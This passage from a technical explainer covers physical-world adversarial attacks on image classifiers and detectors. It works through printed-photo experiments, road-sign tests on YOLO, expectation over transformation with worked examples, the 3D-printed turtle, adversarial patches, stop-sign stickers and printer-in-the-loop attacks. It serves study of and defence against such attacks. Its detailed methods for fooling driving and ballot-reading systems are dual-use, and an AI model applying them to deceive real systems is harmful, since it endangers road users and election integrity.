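| BIM | Filtered | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | Random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| Least-likely-class | Filtered | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

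A low destruction rate can overstate an attack's success, because photography causes some errors by itself. In the filtered sets at ε = 16, the network misclassified 94.9% of the photos of FGSM images, but also 18.2% of the photos of the clean originals, so the attack added 76.7 points to the error rate. BIM added 33.3 points and the least-likely-class method 8.3, so the ranking of the methods stays the same. At ε = 2, the least-likely-class method did not lower accuracy. The network classified 93.1% of the attacked photos correctly, compared with 92.2% of the clean ones.

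The printed images could also fool a model other than the one used to compute them. In a demonstration, a phone app that recognised a printed photograph of a washer mislabelled the adversarial versions.

### Why the ranking reversed

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks use subtler perturbations, in which the changes to different pixels depend closely on one another. In the earlier two-pixel example, BIM reached a loss of 2.8 by raising one pixel and lowering the other, so a blur that replaced both changes with their average would return the loss to 0.

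Perturbation size could also explain the reversal. Kurakin and colleagues note that iterative attacks, unlike FGSM, don't always use the full budget, and the rates for FGSM at different budgets show that smaller perturbations are easier to destroy.

In the random sets, perturbation size alone might explain BIM's destruction rate. The rate at ε = 16 lies between FGSM's rates at ε = 4 and ε = 8, as would be expected if BIM had moved the average pixel by four to eight levels. Size is a less convincing explanation in the filtered sets, where FGSM at ε = 2 survived photography more often than BIM at ε = 16. BIM took 20 steps of one level each, so even if every step had gone up or down at random, the average pixel would have ended about 3.5 levels from its original value. BIM's perturbation was therefore probably larger than FGSM's two levels. The comparison of survival is rough because the two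 methods' filtered sets contain different images.

Filtering helped the attacker with FGSM, as expected, but it raised the destruction rate with the iterative attacks. Kurakin and colleagues infer that the iterative attacks often reach high confidence through fine adjustments that are lost when the image is photographed.

The choice of images may also have contributed. A single step produces a confident error on relatively few images, and these may be images that are difficult for the network anyway. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 81.8% of the clean photos in FGSM's filtered set and 95.8% of those in the least-likely-class method's set. Selection can't explain the whole reversal, though, since the attacks ranked in the same order on randomly chosen images.

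### Brightness, blur and noise

To separate the effects of photography, Kurakin and colleagues applied digital transformations to adversarial examples made from 1,000 images at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% to 90% of the examples from the iterative attacks. No transformation destroyed every adversarial example, and the FGSM examples again survived most often.

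Changes in brightness and contrast have little effect because brightening adds the same amount to every pixel, which leaves the perturbation unchanged, and a change in contrast multiplies the image and the perturbation by the same factor. Blur averages neighbouring pixels, so opposite changes cancel, and JPEG stores fine detail less precisely.

The effect of noise is more surprising, since noise would mostly cancel out on a linear classifier. Noise undid many iterative attacks, which suggests that they had ended on the kind of narrow peaks where attacks also transfer poorly.

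Graese and Rozsa (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, drew a much stronger conclusion from similar tests, calling adversarial examples an "academic curiosity" for systems that read text. They simulated scanning and photography and found that these small transformations undid the attacks. Converting scanned text to pure black and white neutralised almost all of them. But an attacker who knows about the conversion can include it in the optimisation, for example with BPDA, so defeating attacks that ignore it isn't enough to support their conclusion.

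### Later tests on paper

Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated the photo experiment with six images, a colour laser printer and an iPhone. The target, ResNet-50, classified five of the six clean images correctly both on screen and on paper. After a PGD attack at ε = 4/255, it classified none correctly on screen and three correctly on paper.

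They then used BPDA, with the real printer and camera in place of a defence's clean-up step. At each step, they printed and photographed the current image, computed the gradient on the photo and applied it to the digital pixels. At the same ε, the network classified none of the six printed images correctly, although it still got three right on screen. Six images are too few for a reliable success rate, but the result shows that an attack with a small ε can still work after printing if the attacker optimises for the printed version.

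Small samples are a common problem in physical tests because researchers have to make and photograph real objects. For example, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) tested printed decals on two model vehicles and concluded that its physical sample was too small to show whether the attack was weaker in reality than in simulation.

Mahmood and colleagues ran a larger experiment, using Auto-PGD to make classifiers read 500 empty bubbles on ballot papers as filled in. At ε = 16/255, the digital attack fooled all six of their models every time. When the attacks were printed, a simple linear classifier and one vision transformer remained very vulnerable, but two models that had been highly vulnerable to the digital attack were not especially vulnerable. Robustness to a digital attack therefore didn't predict robustness to the printed one.

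For two of the models, a larger budget sometimes made the printed attack less successful. In a digital test this would be a warning sign of gradient masking, but Mahmood and colleagues point out that their attack did not account for the noise from printing and scanning.

### Do distance and angle protect a moving car?

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat sheets from roughly straight ahead, but a car approaching a road sign records it at many sizes and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation makes existing attacks largely harmless. An attack might hide a stop sign at one distance, they said, but the car would recognise the sign in most other video frames and could take a majority vote.

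They tested the argument on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects in a scene. They computed attacks on 100 photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The FGSM budget was 51 levels out of 255, which they made large to favour the attacker. The table shows how often YOLO detected the printed signs.

| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
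|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| BIM | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

At 0.5 metres, BIM more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, none of the attacks made much difference, but YOLO also missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections left to prevent. A majority vote over frames like these would miss real stop signs too.

Distance didn't always weaken an attack. Lu and colleagues also computed attacks on a separate traffic-sign classifier, then printed the images and tested them on YOLO. FGSM reduced detection from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. They attribute this to coarser patterns, which remain visible from farther away.

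For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the attacked signs. It labelled one a sports ball, but only in two frames. The test used only a few signs, and Lu and colleagues say that the camera wasn't close enough to pick up the perturbations. There was even less evidence about the effect of angle. From about 20 centimetres away, one attacked poster was labelled a "toilet" at a single angle.

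In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow responded that the attacks "do clearly interfere" with the detector. This is true of the results at 0.5 metres.

The experiments do support the narrower claim that an attack computed for one view often fails in another. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) found the same weakness when they enlarged an attacked picture by factors from one to five. The PGD version fooled the classifier only at its original size.

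However, none of the attacks in the road-sign experiments were designed to work from more than one view, so their failure is weak evidence about attacks that are. Lu and colleagues recognised this and asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions. Athalye produced one within days, using expectation over transformation.

The Illinois group then tested detectors on stop signs that another team had designed to fool a classifier from several distances and angles (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). YOLO and Faster R-CNN found them about as reliably as ordinary signs. The other team had cropped each image closely around the sign and resized it before classification, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign itself and rarely places its box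 exactly, so the pattern also has to work when it is shifted within the box. But the signs weren't designed to fool these detectors, and the group didn't claim that detectors were immune.

Two months later, the group fooled Faster R-CNN with its own attack. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs. Three patterns reliably hid the sign when pasted digitally into other videos. When printed, two had little effect. The third, which had much more extreme changes, lowered the detection rate to 37%, compared with 74% for a real sign nearby.

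## Expectation over transformation: optimising over random views

Each road-sign attack was computed for a single view. Expectation over transformation (EOT) instead searches for one altered image that fools the classifier in most of a large set of random views.

Athalye and Sutskever introduced the method in 2017. The formulas and results below come from the final version of the paper, which Athalye wrote with Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and Kevin Kwok.

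### The objective

Let T be the transformation distribution, the set of random changes with their probabilities. Let t be one transformation drawn from it, and y′ the class the attacker wants. If the altered image is x′, the classifier receives t(x′). The attacker's problem is

maximise E_t[log P(y′ | t(x′))] over x′, subject to E_t[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε and 0 ≤ x′_i ≤ 1 for every i

Here E_t is the average over T, and d measures the difference between two images. If T contains only the transformation that leaves the image unchanged, this is an ordinary targeted attack.

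The distance d compares the altered and original images after both have gone through the same transformation, so it measures the difference a viewer would see. This matters most when x is the colour pattern on a solid object, because a large change to the pattern may be barely visible if the object is far from the camera.

In practice, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues replace the limit ε with a penalty:

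maximise E_t[log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂]

LAB encodes colours so that the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. The constant λ sets how much a visible change lowers a candidate's score. Suppose one candidate has an average log-probability of −0.2 and an average visible difference of 10, and another has −0.5 and 4. With λ = 0.1 they score −1.2 and −0.9, so the less visible one scores higher. Lowering λ to 0.01 changes the scores to −0.3 and −0.54, and the more visible one then has the higher score.

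A low enough average loss also guarantees that the attack succeeds in most views. The loss in each view is −log P(y′), which is never negative and is at least log 2 ≈ 0.69 whenever the target class has probability one half or less. If the average loss is 0.1, the target's probability can be that low in at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of views. In the other views, at least about 86% of them, the target has probability above one half, so the classifier chooses it.

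### One iteration

Nobody can compute the average over infinitely many transformations, so the attack estimates it from a sample:

1. Draw K transformations t₁, …, t_K at random from T.
2. Apply each one to the current image x′ and to the original x.
3. Run each transformed copy of x′ through the classifier, and compute the log-probability of the target minus the penalty.
4. Use backpropagation to carry each gradient back through the classifier and then through the transformation, to the pixels of the untransformed x′.
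5. Average the K gradients.
6. Move x′ a small step in the direction that raises the objective.
7. Clip every pixel to the valid range.
8. Return to step 1 and draw new transformations.

Step 5 works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, as Athalye and colleagues point out in their work on obfuscated gradients:

∇E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[∇f(t(x))]

Readers who want to run the method can follow the code in Athalye's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, which builds up to a robust example.

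EOT changes the function that the attacker maximises, and the attacker still needs a method of maximising it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used projected gradient descent. Because the penalty replaces the perturbation budget, the only projection left is the clipping in step 7. Many later attacks keep a strict ℓ∞ budget and put the averaged gradient into the usual PGD step, here for an untargeted attack:

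x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + α sign((1/K) Σ_j ∇ₓL(t_j(x_k), y)))

An attack can therefore use EOT or PGD alone or combine them, so it makes little sense to ask whether EOT is stronger than PGD. Averaging doesn't replace the search. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that EOT gives a better estimate of the gradient at the current image but no information about the gradient a short distance away. A one-step EOT attack would have the same trouble with a curved loss surface as FGSM.

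### Two positions and four pixels

In this example, a linear classifier chooses the target class when the score w·x + b is above 0, with w = (1.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5) and b = −1.2. All four pixels of the original image are 0.5, so the score is −0.2. Half the time, the camera shifts the image one pixel to the right, and the last pixel becomes the first. The original image is uniform, so it scores −0.2 in both positions.

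To keep the arithmetic simple, let the attacker maximise the average score instead of the average log-probability. Without the shift, the gradient is w. With the shift, the first pixel lands in the second position, so its weight is −0.5 instead of 1.5. Carrying the gradient back through the shift gives (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5, 1.5). The average of the two gradients is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

An attack computed for the unshifted image follows the signs of w. EOT follows the signs of the average.

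| Perturbation | Change in score, unshifted | Change in score, shifted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view: ε(+, −, +, −) | +4ε | −4ε | 0 |
| EOT: ε(+, +, +, +) | +2ε | +2ε | +2ε |

In the shifted position, the one-view attack increases the classifier's confidence in the right answer. EOT works in both positions but has half the effect in each. Raising the score above 0 requires a budget above 0.05 for the one-view attack and above 0.1 for EOT.

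No other perturbation lets the attacker succeed in both positions with a smaller budget. The average change in the score over the two positions is half the sum of the four pixel changes, so it can't exceed 2ε, and the smaller of the two score changes can't exceed the average.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues report the same pattern in real attacks. An image that has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees generally needs a smaller perturbation than one that has to survive rotation, translation and rescaling.

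### Views that the average neglects

An attack can have a high average gain without succeeding in every view. If the camera shifts the four-pixel image only 10% of the time, the average gradient becomes (1.3, −0.3, 1.3, −0.3), which has the same signs as w, so EOT produces the one-view attack. Its average gain is 3.2ε, better than the 2ε from raising every pixel, but it fails whenever the shift occurs. The average gradient's signs differ from those of w only when the shift is more than 25% likely.

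The log-probability in the real objective reduces this neglect. Its gradient in each view is roughly proportional to 1 − P(y′), so a view in which the target has a probability of 10% counts about 18 times as much as one in which it has 95%. The attack therefore gives more weight to the views where it is failing, but a sufficiently rare view still has little influence on the average.

*Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) reports that examples made with EOT still fail under some transformations. It proposes maxima over transformation (MaxOT), which searches for the transformations that most weaken the attack and optimises the example against those instead of the average. In the four-pixel case, a worst-case attacker would raise every pixel however rare the shift was. But one nearly impossible view could then determine the whole perturbation and weaken it under other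 views, so an attacker who needs most photographs to work has reason to prefer the average.

### How many views each step needs

The average of K sampled gradients is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the expected gradient. If one entry of the gradient has a standard deviation of σ across views, its estimate has a standard error of σ/√K, so halving the error takes four times as many views.

In the four-pixel example with equally likely positions, each entry of the gradient is either 1.5 or −0.5, so its mean is 0.5 and σ is 1. With four views, the standard error is 0.5, as large as the mean itself. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign, so what matters is how often the sign is wrong:

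| Views per step, K | Chance that a given pixel moves the wrong way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 5.5% |
| 30 | 0.3% |

If each step uses one random view, each pixel's value is as likely to decrease as increase. Taking more steps doesn't help, because the increases and decreases keep cancelling out.

The attack has to average the gradients first and take the sign afterwards. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 in one view and −1 in each of two others, all equally likely. The average is +1/3, so raising the pixel helps. But two of the three signs are negative, so an attack that follows the sign of one random view at a time will lower the pixel in about two steps out of three. Plain gradient steps don't have this problem because their size scales with the gradient, so one +3 step outweighs two −1 steps.

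Each view needs a forward and a backward pass, so the number of pairs of passes per image is the number of steps times K, the number of views per step. An attack with 1,000 steps and 40 views per step takes 40,000 pairs, 20 times as many as the most thorough PGD test in Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results. Running time grows less if the hardware can process all the views at once, but according to the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, this requires enough memory for K copies of every image in the batch.

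With a fixed number of gradients, the attacker has to choose between more steps and more views. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, cite a standard result for smooth, convex problems. After T plain gradient steps, the remaining error is at most proportional to

1/T + σ/√T

Averaging K views per step turns the second term into σ/√(KT), which depends only on the total number of gradients. The first term shrinks only with more steps. This suggests using many steps with few views each. The formula is only a rough guide, because a deep network's loss isn't convex and ℓ∞ attacks take signed steps.

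Experiments agree with it when the views are not too varied. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. They used 50 gradients per image, split into either ten steps of five views or 50 steps of one view. With either split, untargeted attacks succeeded on 100% of images and targeted attacks on 99%. Successive steps used different rotations, so even the attack with one view per step averaged over rotations as it iterated.

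The result changed when the classifier added strong random noise to the image. Using 1,000 gradients in total, the attack reached the target on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten views at each, compared with 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one view each. Gao and colleagues conclude that averaging within each step helps only when there is enough randomness.

Other measurements, all on defences that randomise the input, give no single best value of K. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that using five views instead of one substantially improved a transfer attack, but using ten added little more and took much longer. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), the EOT direction became more similar to that of a stronger reference attack as K grew, but by less each time, and the researchers settled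 on ten views.

In *DRIFT* (2025), the number of views needed, K, depended on the perturbation budget. At ε = 1/255, increasing K from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 5.8 points, with only 1.1 of those coming from the increase from 10 to 20. At ε = 8/255, robust accuracy fell by about 19 points, with 6.3 coming from that last doubling. Twenty views were therefore too few to show how weak the defence was at this budget. A sensible check is to double K and see whether robust accuracy changes.

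### Averaging before or after the loss

EOT computes a loss for each view and averages the losses. The attacker could instead average the classifier's outputs over the views and compute a single loss from the result. The two methods can rank images differently. Suppose the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.9 in one view of an altered image and 0.1 in another, but 0.4 in both views of a second image. The average log-probability is −1.20 for the first image and −0.92 for the second, so the second scores higher under EOT. The log of the average probability is −0.69 for the first and −0.92 for the second, so the first scores higher under the other method.

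Averaging the losses suits attacks that use a physical object, because the model classifies each photograph separately. If the model itself combines several random views before making a prediction, averaging the outputs is more suitable.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested both on a classifier of this second kind, which applies a random series of up to 14 transformations to each copy of the image and averages the resulting probabilities. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ran untargeted attacks with ε = 16/255 and 200 steps. The table shows the classifier's remaining accuracy.

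| Attack | 5 views | 10 views | 20 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOT: average the cross-entropy losses | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| Average the probabilities, then compute cross-entropy | 73.8% | 70.7% | 68.5% |
| Average the logits, then subtract the correct class's from the largest wrong one | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |

The two methods that average the outputs improved steadily with more views, but plain EOT didn't improve. Sitawarin and colleagues link the ranking to variance, since the weakest attack had the noisiest gradients and the strongest had the least noisy. Variance can't be the whole explanation, though, because going from 5 views to 20 halves the sampling error, which should have helped plain EOT too.

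The weighting of the views may also be part of the problem. Because the untargeted cross-entropy gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident of the correct class, a view with a correct-class probability of 0.01 gets about 99 times the weight of a view with 0.99. The attack therefore concentrates on views where it has already succeeded. The targeted objective of Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues tends to give more weight to views where the attack has not yet succeeded. Averaging the logits and taking a difference gives every view the same weight, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) also averages the logits before computing the loss when it attacks randomised classifiers.

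### Flat images

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues first tested EOT against Inception v3, using the first 1,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and a random target class for each. They drew every parameter uniformly from the ranges in the table, which also lists the ranges for their later experiments with solid objects.

| Transformation | Flat images | Simulated objects | Printed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
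| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Translation | anywhere within the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background | – | solid colour, 0.1 to 1.0 | solid colour, 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Brightness, added | −0.05 to 0.05 | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel, added | – | – | −0.15 to 0.15 |
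| Each colour channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

All the transformations of flat images have the form Ax + b. A rotation, for example, makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, and brightening adds a constant. Step 4 of the attack therefore only requires multiplying the classifier's gradient by the transpose of A.

The researchers tested each finished example on 1,000 new random transformations and measured how often the classifier chose the target, a share they call the example's adversariality. It averaged 96.4% over the 1,000 images, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The classifier gave the correct answer in 0.9% of views.

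The transformations alone caused many errors, since the classifier correctly classified only 70.0% of the views of the unaltered images. But they can't explain the targeted successes, because the unaltered images received the target label in only 0.01% of views.

### Differentiating through a 3D renderer

For a 3D object, the attacker keeps the shape fixed and changes the texture, a flat image that wraps around the surface. The transformation t is now a rendering program that turns the texture into an image of the object in a random pose, at a random distance and against a random background.

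Backpropagating through a renderer sounds difficult because rotation and perspective are not linear. But the attacker needs only the derivative with respect to the texture, and once the program has fixed the pose, the lighting and the background, the image is linear in the texture:

t(x) = Mx + b

Each row of M contains the weights used to compute one rendered pixel from the texture's pixels, and b contains the background and any added light.

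For example, suppose that a rendered pixel falls between two texture pixels, p and q, and takes 70% of its colour from p and 30% from q. The lighting multiplies the colour by 0.8 and adds 0.05. The rendered value is then

0.8 × (0.7p + 0.3q) + 0.05 = 0.56p + 0.24q + 0.05

If the classifier's gradient for this rendered pixel is 2, the pixel contributes 1.12 to the gradient for p and 0.48 to the gradient for q. When a texture pixel affects several rendered pixels, its gradient is the sum of their contributions. A texture pixel on the far side of the object affects no rendered pixels, so its gradient is zero in that pose. The attack therefore needs many poses to colour the whole surface.

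Renderers already compute which part of the texture appears at each point on the screen. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues modified one to output this information and used it to build M and b for every new pose.

New poses took a lot of computation, so each batch of 40 views included at least 8 new ones and reused the rest from the previous batch. If every batch added exactly 8, a pose would stay in use for five steps on average. Reuse saves rendering time, but the classifier still processes all 40 views at every step. Reuse also makes successive gradients less independent, so averaging across steps removes less of the sampling error.

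The test used ten 3D models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. Each model had 20 random targets, giving 200 adversarial textures. The researchers tested each texture on 100 random poses. Adversariality averaged 83.4%, and the classifier recognised the true object in 1.1% of views, compared with 68.8% for the original textures. Adversariality varied much more than for flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of weak examples.

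The changes to the 3D objects were also more visible. The average LAB difference per pixel was about 100 times as large as for the flat images, although the comparison isn't controlled because the two experiments didn't use the same values of λ. For each 3D example, the researchers tried four values of λ and, according to the paper, kept the smallest one that gave an adversariality above 90%. They probably meant the largest, since a smaller λ permits a more visible change.

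### The turtle and the baseball

The researchers then made two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, with a commercial colour 3D printer. The randomly chosen targets were "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball.

Colours varied unpredictably from one print to the next, so no fixed colour correction would have suited every print. The attack therefore treated the printing error as one more random transformation, varying the strength of each colour channel by up to 30% in either direction. It also used a wider range of lighting and added camera noise.

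They photographed each object 100 times from a variety of viewpoints. The classifier had recognised unaltered prints of both objects every time.

| Object | Target class | Other wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 16 | 2 |
| Baseball | 59 | 31 | 10 |

Any of ImageNet's five turtle classes counted as correct for the turtle. Judged as untargeted, the attack succeeded in 98 photographs of the turtle and 90 of the baseball.

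Many of the other wrong answers were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster" and "assault rifle". The classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". Counting only exact target labels therefore understates how far the texture moved the classifier towards the intended kind of object.

The experiment proved that a solid object can fool a classifier from many sides, since one example is enough to prove that. It is much weaker evidence about how often such attacks succeed, because the researchers printed only two objects. They also chose the viewpoints by walking around the objects and moving them by hand. The 82% therefore applies only to those photographs and doesn't estimate a success rate over any defined range of angles and distances.

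### Views outside the distribution

EOT optimises only for the transformations that the attacker includes and guarantees nothing about others. The tests on flat images and simulated objects drew new transformations from the same distributions as the attack. They show that the examples didn't depend on the particular views sampled during optimisation, but not whether the examples would work outside those distributions, for example at a rotation of 60 degrees.

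The printed objects tested the attack beyond simulation, because no simulation reproduces a printer, a room and a camera exactly. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues call their simulation a crude approximation. It worked even under very different lighting, probably because the simulated ranges were wide enough to cover most of what the camera recorded. They suggest that more faithful printing, or a more precise model of the printer's errors, would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

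Widening the ranges further eventually makes the attack impossible. In the extreme case, a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. The classifier's input then no longer depends on the altered image, so no perturbation can affect its answer.

An attack can also fail when each view preserves the whole image. Suppose half of the views invert the colours, turning every pixel value x into 1 − x. For a linear classifier with weight vector w for the target class, the gradient of the target's score is w in the normal views and −w in the inverted ones, so they average to zero. Any change that raises the score in one kind of view lowers it by the same amount in the other, so a larger budget doesn't help.

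## Physical attacks since the 3D-printed turtle

The turtle's texture was designed for one object. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) used EOT, averaging over many scenes as well, to design a printed sticker that makes a classifier give a chosen answer whatever else is in the photograph.

### A sticker for any scene

The attacker leaves the objects in the scene alone and sets no limit on the sticker's colours. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image that results from applying a transformation t, such as a rotation, to the patch p and pasting it over photograph x at position l. The attack solves

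maximise E[log P(y′ | A(p, x, l, t))] over p

where y′ is the target class and the average runs over photographs, positions, sizes and rotations. Each step works as in EOT, except that every random view also uses a new photograph. Backpropagation carries the gradient to the patch's pixels only.

A patch can be a much larger change than the perturbations in earlier sections. Changing every value by 0.5 in a patch that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 43. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 gives a norm of about 12. A network trained to resist small changes may therefore have no protection against a patch.

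Brown and colleagues computed a "toaster" patch using five ImageNet classifiers together. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions on 400 random test images. It was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster at making the classifiers output "toaster". They then printed the patch and put it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 classified the scene as a banana with 97% confidence before the patch was added, and as a toaster with 99% confidence afterwards.

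VGG16 was one of the five networks used to compute the patch, so the attack on it was white-box. The printed patch had some effect on an unrelated phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers hadn't adjusted the patch's colours for printing, which may have weakened it. They advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright.

"Adversarial Patch" argues that its attack works because a classifier must give one label to a picture that may contain several objects. The classifier therefore learns to pick the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent than anything real. If so, an object detector shown a banana next to a patch that classifiers label a toaster should report a toaster where the patch is and still find the banana.

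### Stickers on a stop sign

At about the same time, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked road signs with black and white stickers that look like graffiti. Their attack, called RP2, minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + E[L(x_i + T_i(M·δ), y′)]

The mask M is 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, which keeps the perturbation δ on the sign. The average runs over images x_i of the sign, and T_i rotates and moves the stickers to match the sign's orientation and position in each image.

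Some of those images are real photographs taken at different distances, from different angles and in different light. The others were made on a computer by random cropping, brightness changes and spatial distortions. The turtle attack used only simulated changes, and Eykholt and colleagues argue that these can miss physical effects. A real photograph already includes the camera's blur and noise, so nobody has to model them.

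The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't reproduce, which pushes the perturbation towards colours that it can. For each colour in the perturbation, the attack multiplies together its distances from all the printable colours, then adds up these products. For example, if a printer can produce only black (0) and white (1), a mid-grey of 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a near-white of 0.95 scores about 0.05, and pure black or white scores 0.

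To decide where the stickers should go, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign and penalised its ℓ1 norm, which concentrates the changes in a few areas. They then placed the mask over those areas and ran the attack again with an ℓ2 penalty.

They tested the signs on two classifiers they had built themselves, LISA-CNN (91% clean accuracy) and GTSRB-CNN (95.7%):

| Classifier | Attack | Success with a stationary camera | Success in video frames from a moving car |
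|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Printed poster of the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

In one case, the classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. The results show that a few stickers can fool a known classifier over a range of distances and angles. They are weaker evidence about cars, because the attackers had the classifier's weights, and Lu and colleagues found that the same signs had almost no effect on detectors that had to locate the sign themselves. The video figures are shares of frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 84.8% isn't the share of drives on which a car would misread the sign.

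### Measuring the printer and the camera

An attacker who can measure what the printer and camera do to a patch doesn't need EOT to cover a wide range of guesses.

*TRAP*, a 2026 attack on robots, measures both colour and geometry. It includes the colour network described earlier when it computes gradients. For geometry it uses a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H that maps a flat surface to its image in the camera. Multiplying H by (u, v, 1) gives a vector with three entries, and dividing the first two by the third gives the image position of the surface point (u, v).

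For example, let H have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1). The near corners of a square patch, (0, 0) and (1, 0), stay where they are. The far corner (1, 1) becomes (1, 1, 1.5), which is the point (0.67, 0.67), and (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.67). The far edge shrinks to two thirds of the near edge's length, like the far edge of a tablecloth seen from one end of the table. As with the turtle's renderer, the image is linear in the patch's pixels once H is fixed, so gradients are easy to compute.

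These measurements apply to one camera position and one printer. *TRAP* still applies EOT on top of them to allow for other variation.

### Putting the real printer in the loop

Xu and colleagues avoided modelling the printer by using BPDA, also called a straight-through estimator, with the real printer and camera. In code, this means writing the photo as x + δ + C, where C, the difference between the photo and the digital image, is treated as a constant.

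Their full comparison covers FGSM and 12-step PGD, with and without this estimate, and took 113 printouts: one clean sheet and 14 for each of the eight combinations of budget and method. The table shows how many of the six printed images ResNet-50 still classified correctly, compared with five before the attacks:

| ε | FGSM | FGSM, straight-through | PGD | PGD, straight-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
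| 2/255 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 16/255 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The straight-through version did better in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, but all eight used the same six images, printer and phone.

Blur can give the approximate gradient the wrong sign, although Xu and colleagues claim that the sign is always correct because brightening a digital pixel also brightens it in the photo. Suppose each pixel in the photo takes half its value from the matching digital pixel and a quarter from each of its two neighbours. If the loss gradient at three adjacent photo pixels is −3, 1 and −3, an attack using the straight-through estimate brightens the middle digital pixel to raise the loss. But this brightens all three pixels in the photo, for a total effect of 0.25 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−3) = −1, so the loss falls. Xu and colleagues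 do acknowledge that misaligned cropping breaks the approximation, and they suggest it as one reason the attack remained weaker on paper than on screen.

The method also needs access to a suitable printer and camera throughout the optimisation, and the resulting attack is tailored to one arrangement of them. The researchers leave combining it with EOT to future work. If EOT used 40 views per step, as in the attacks on 3D objects, a 12-step attack would take 480 photographs.

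A second experiment ran entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator whose renderer has no usable gradient. The attack used the full renderer on the forward pass and computed gradients through a simple perspective transform on the backward pass. It targeted a version of Faster R-CNN that detects vehicles and pedestrians, with the patch displayed on a rectangular screen in each of 20 street scenes. The researchers measured AP50, a detection score that counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

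In simulation, where alignment is exact, AP50 was 43.3% with the unaltered picture. Perturbing the picture lowered it to 33.2% at ε = 2/255, 17.1% at 4/255 and 4.2% at 8/255. With no limit on the patch, AP50 fell to 0%, but without the straight-through step it fell only to 38.7%.

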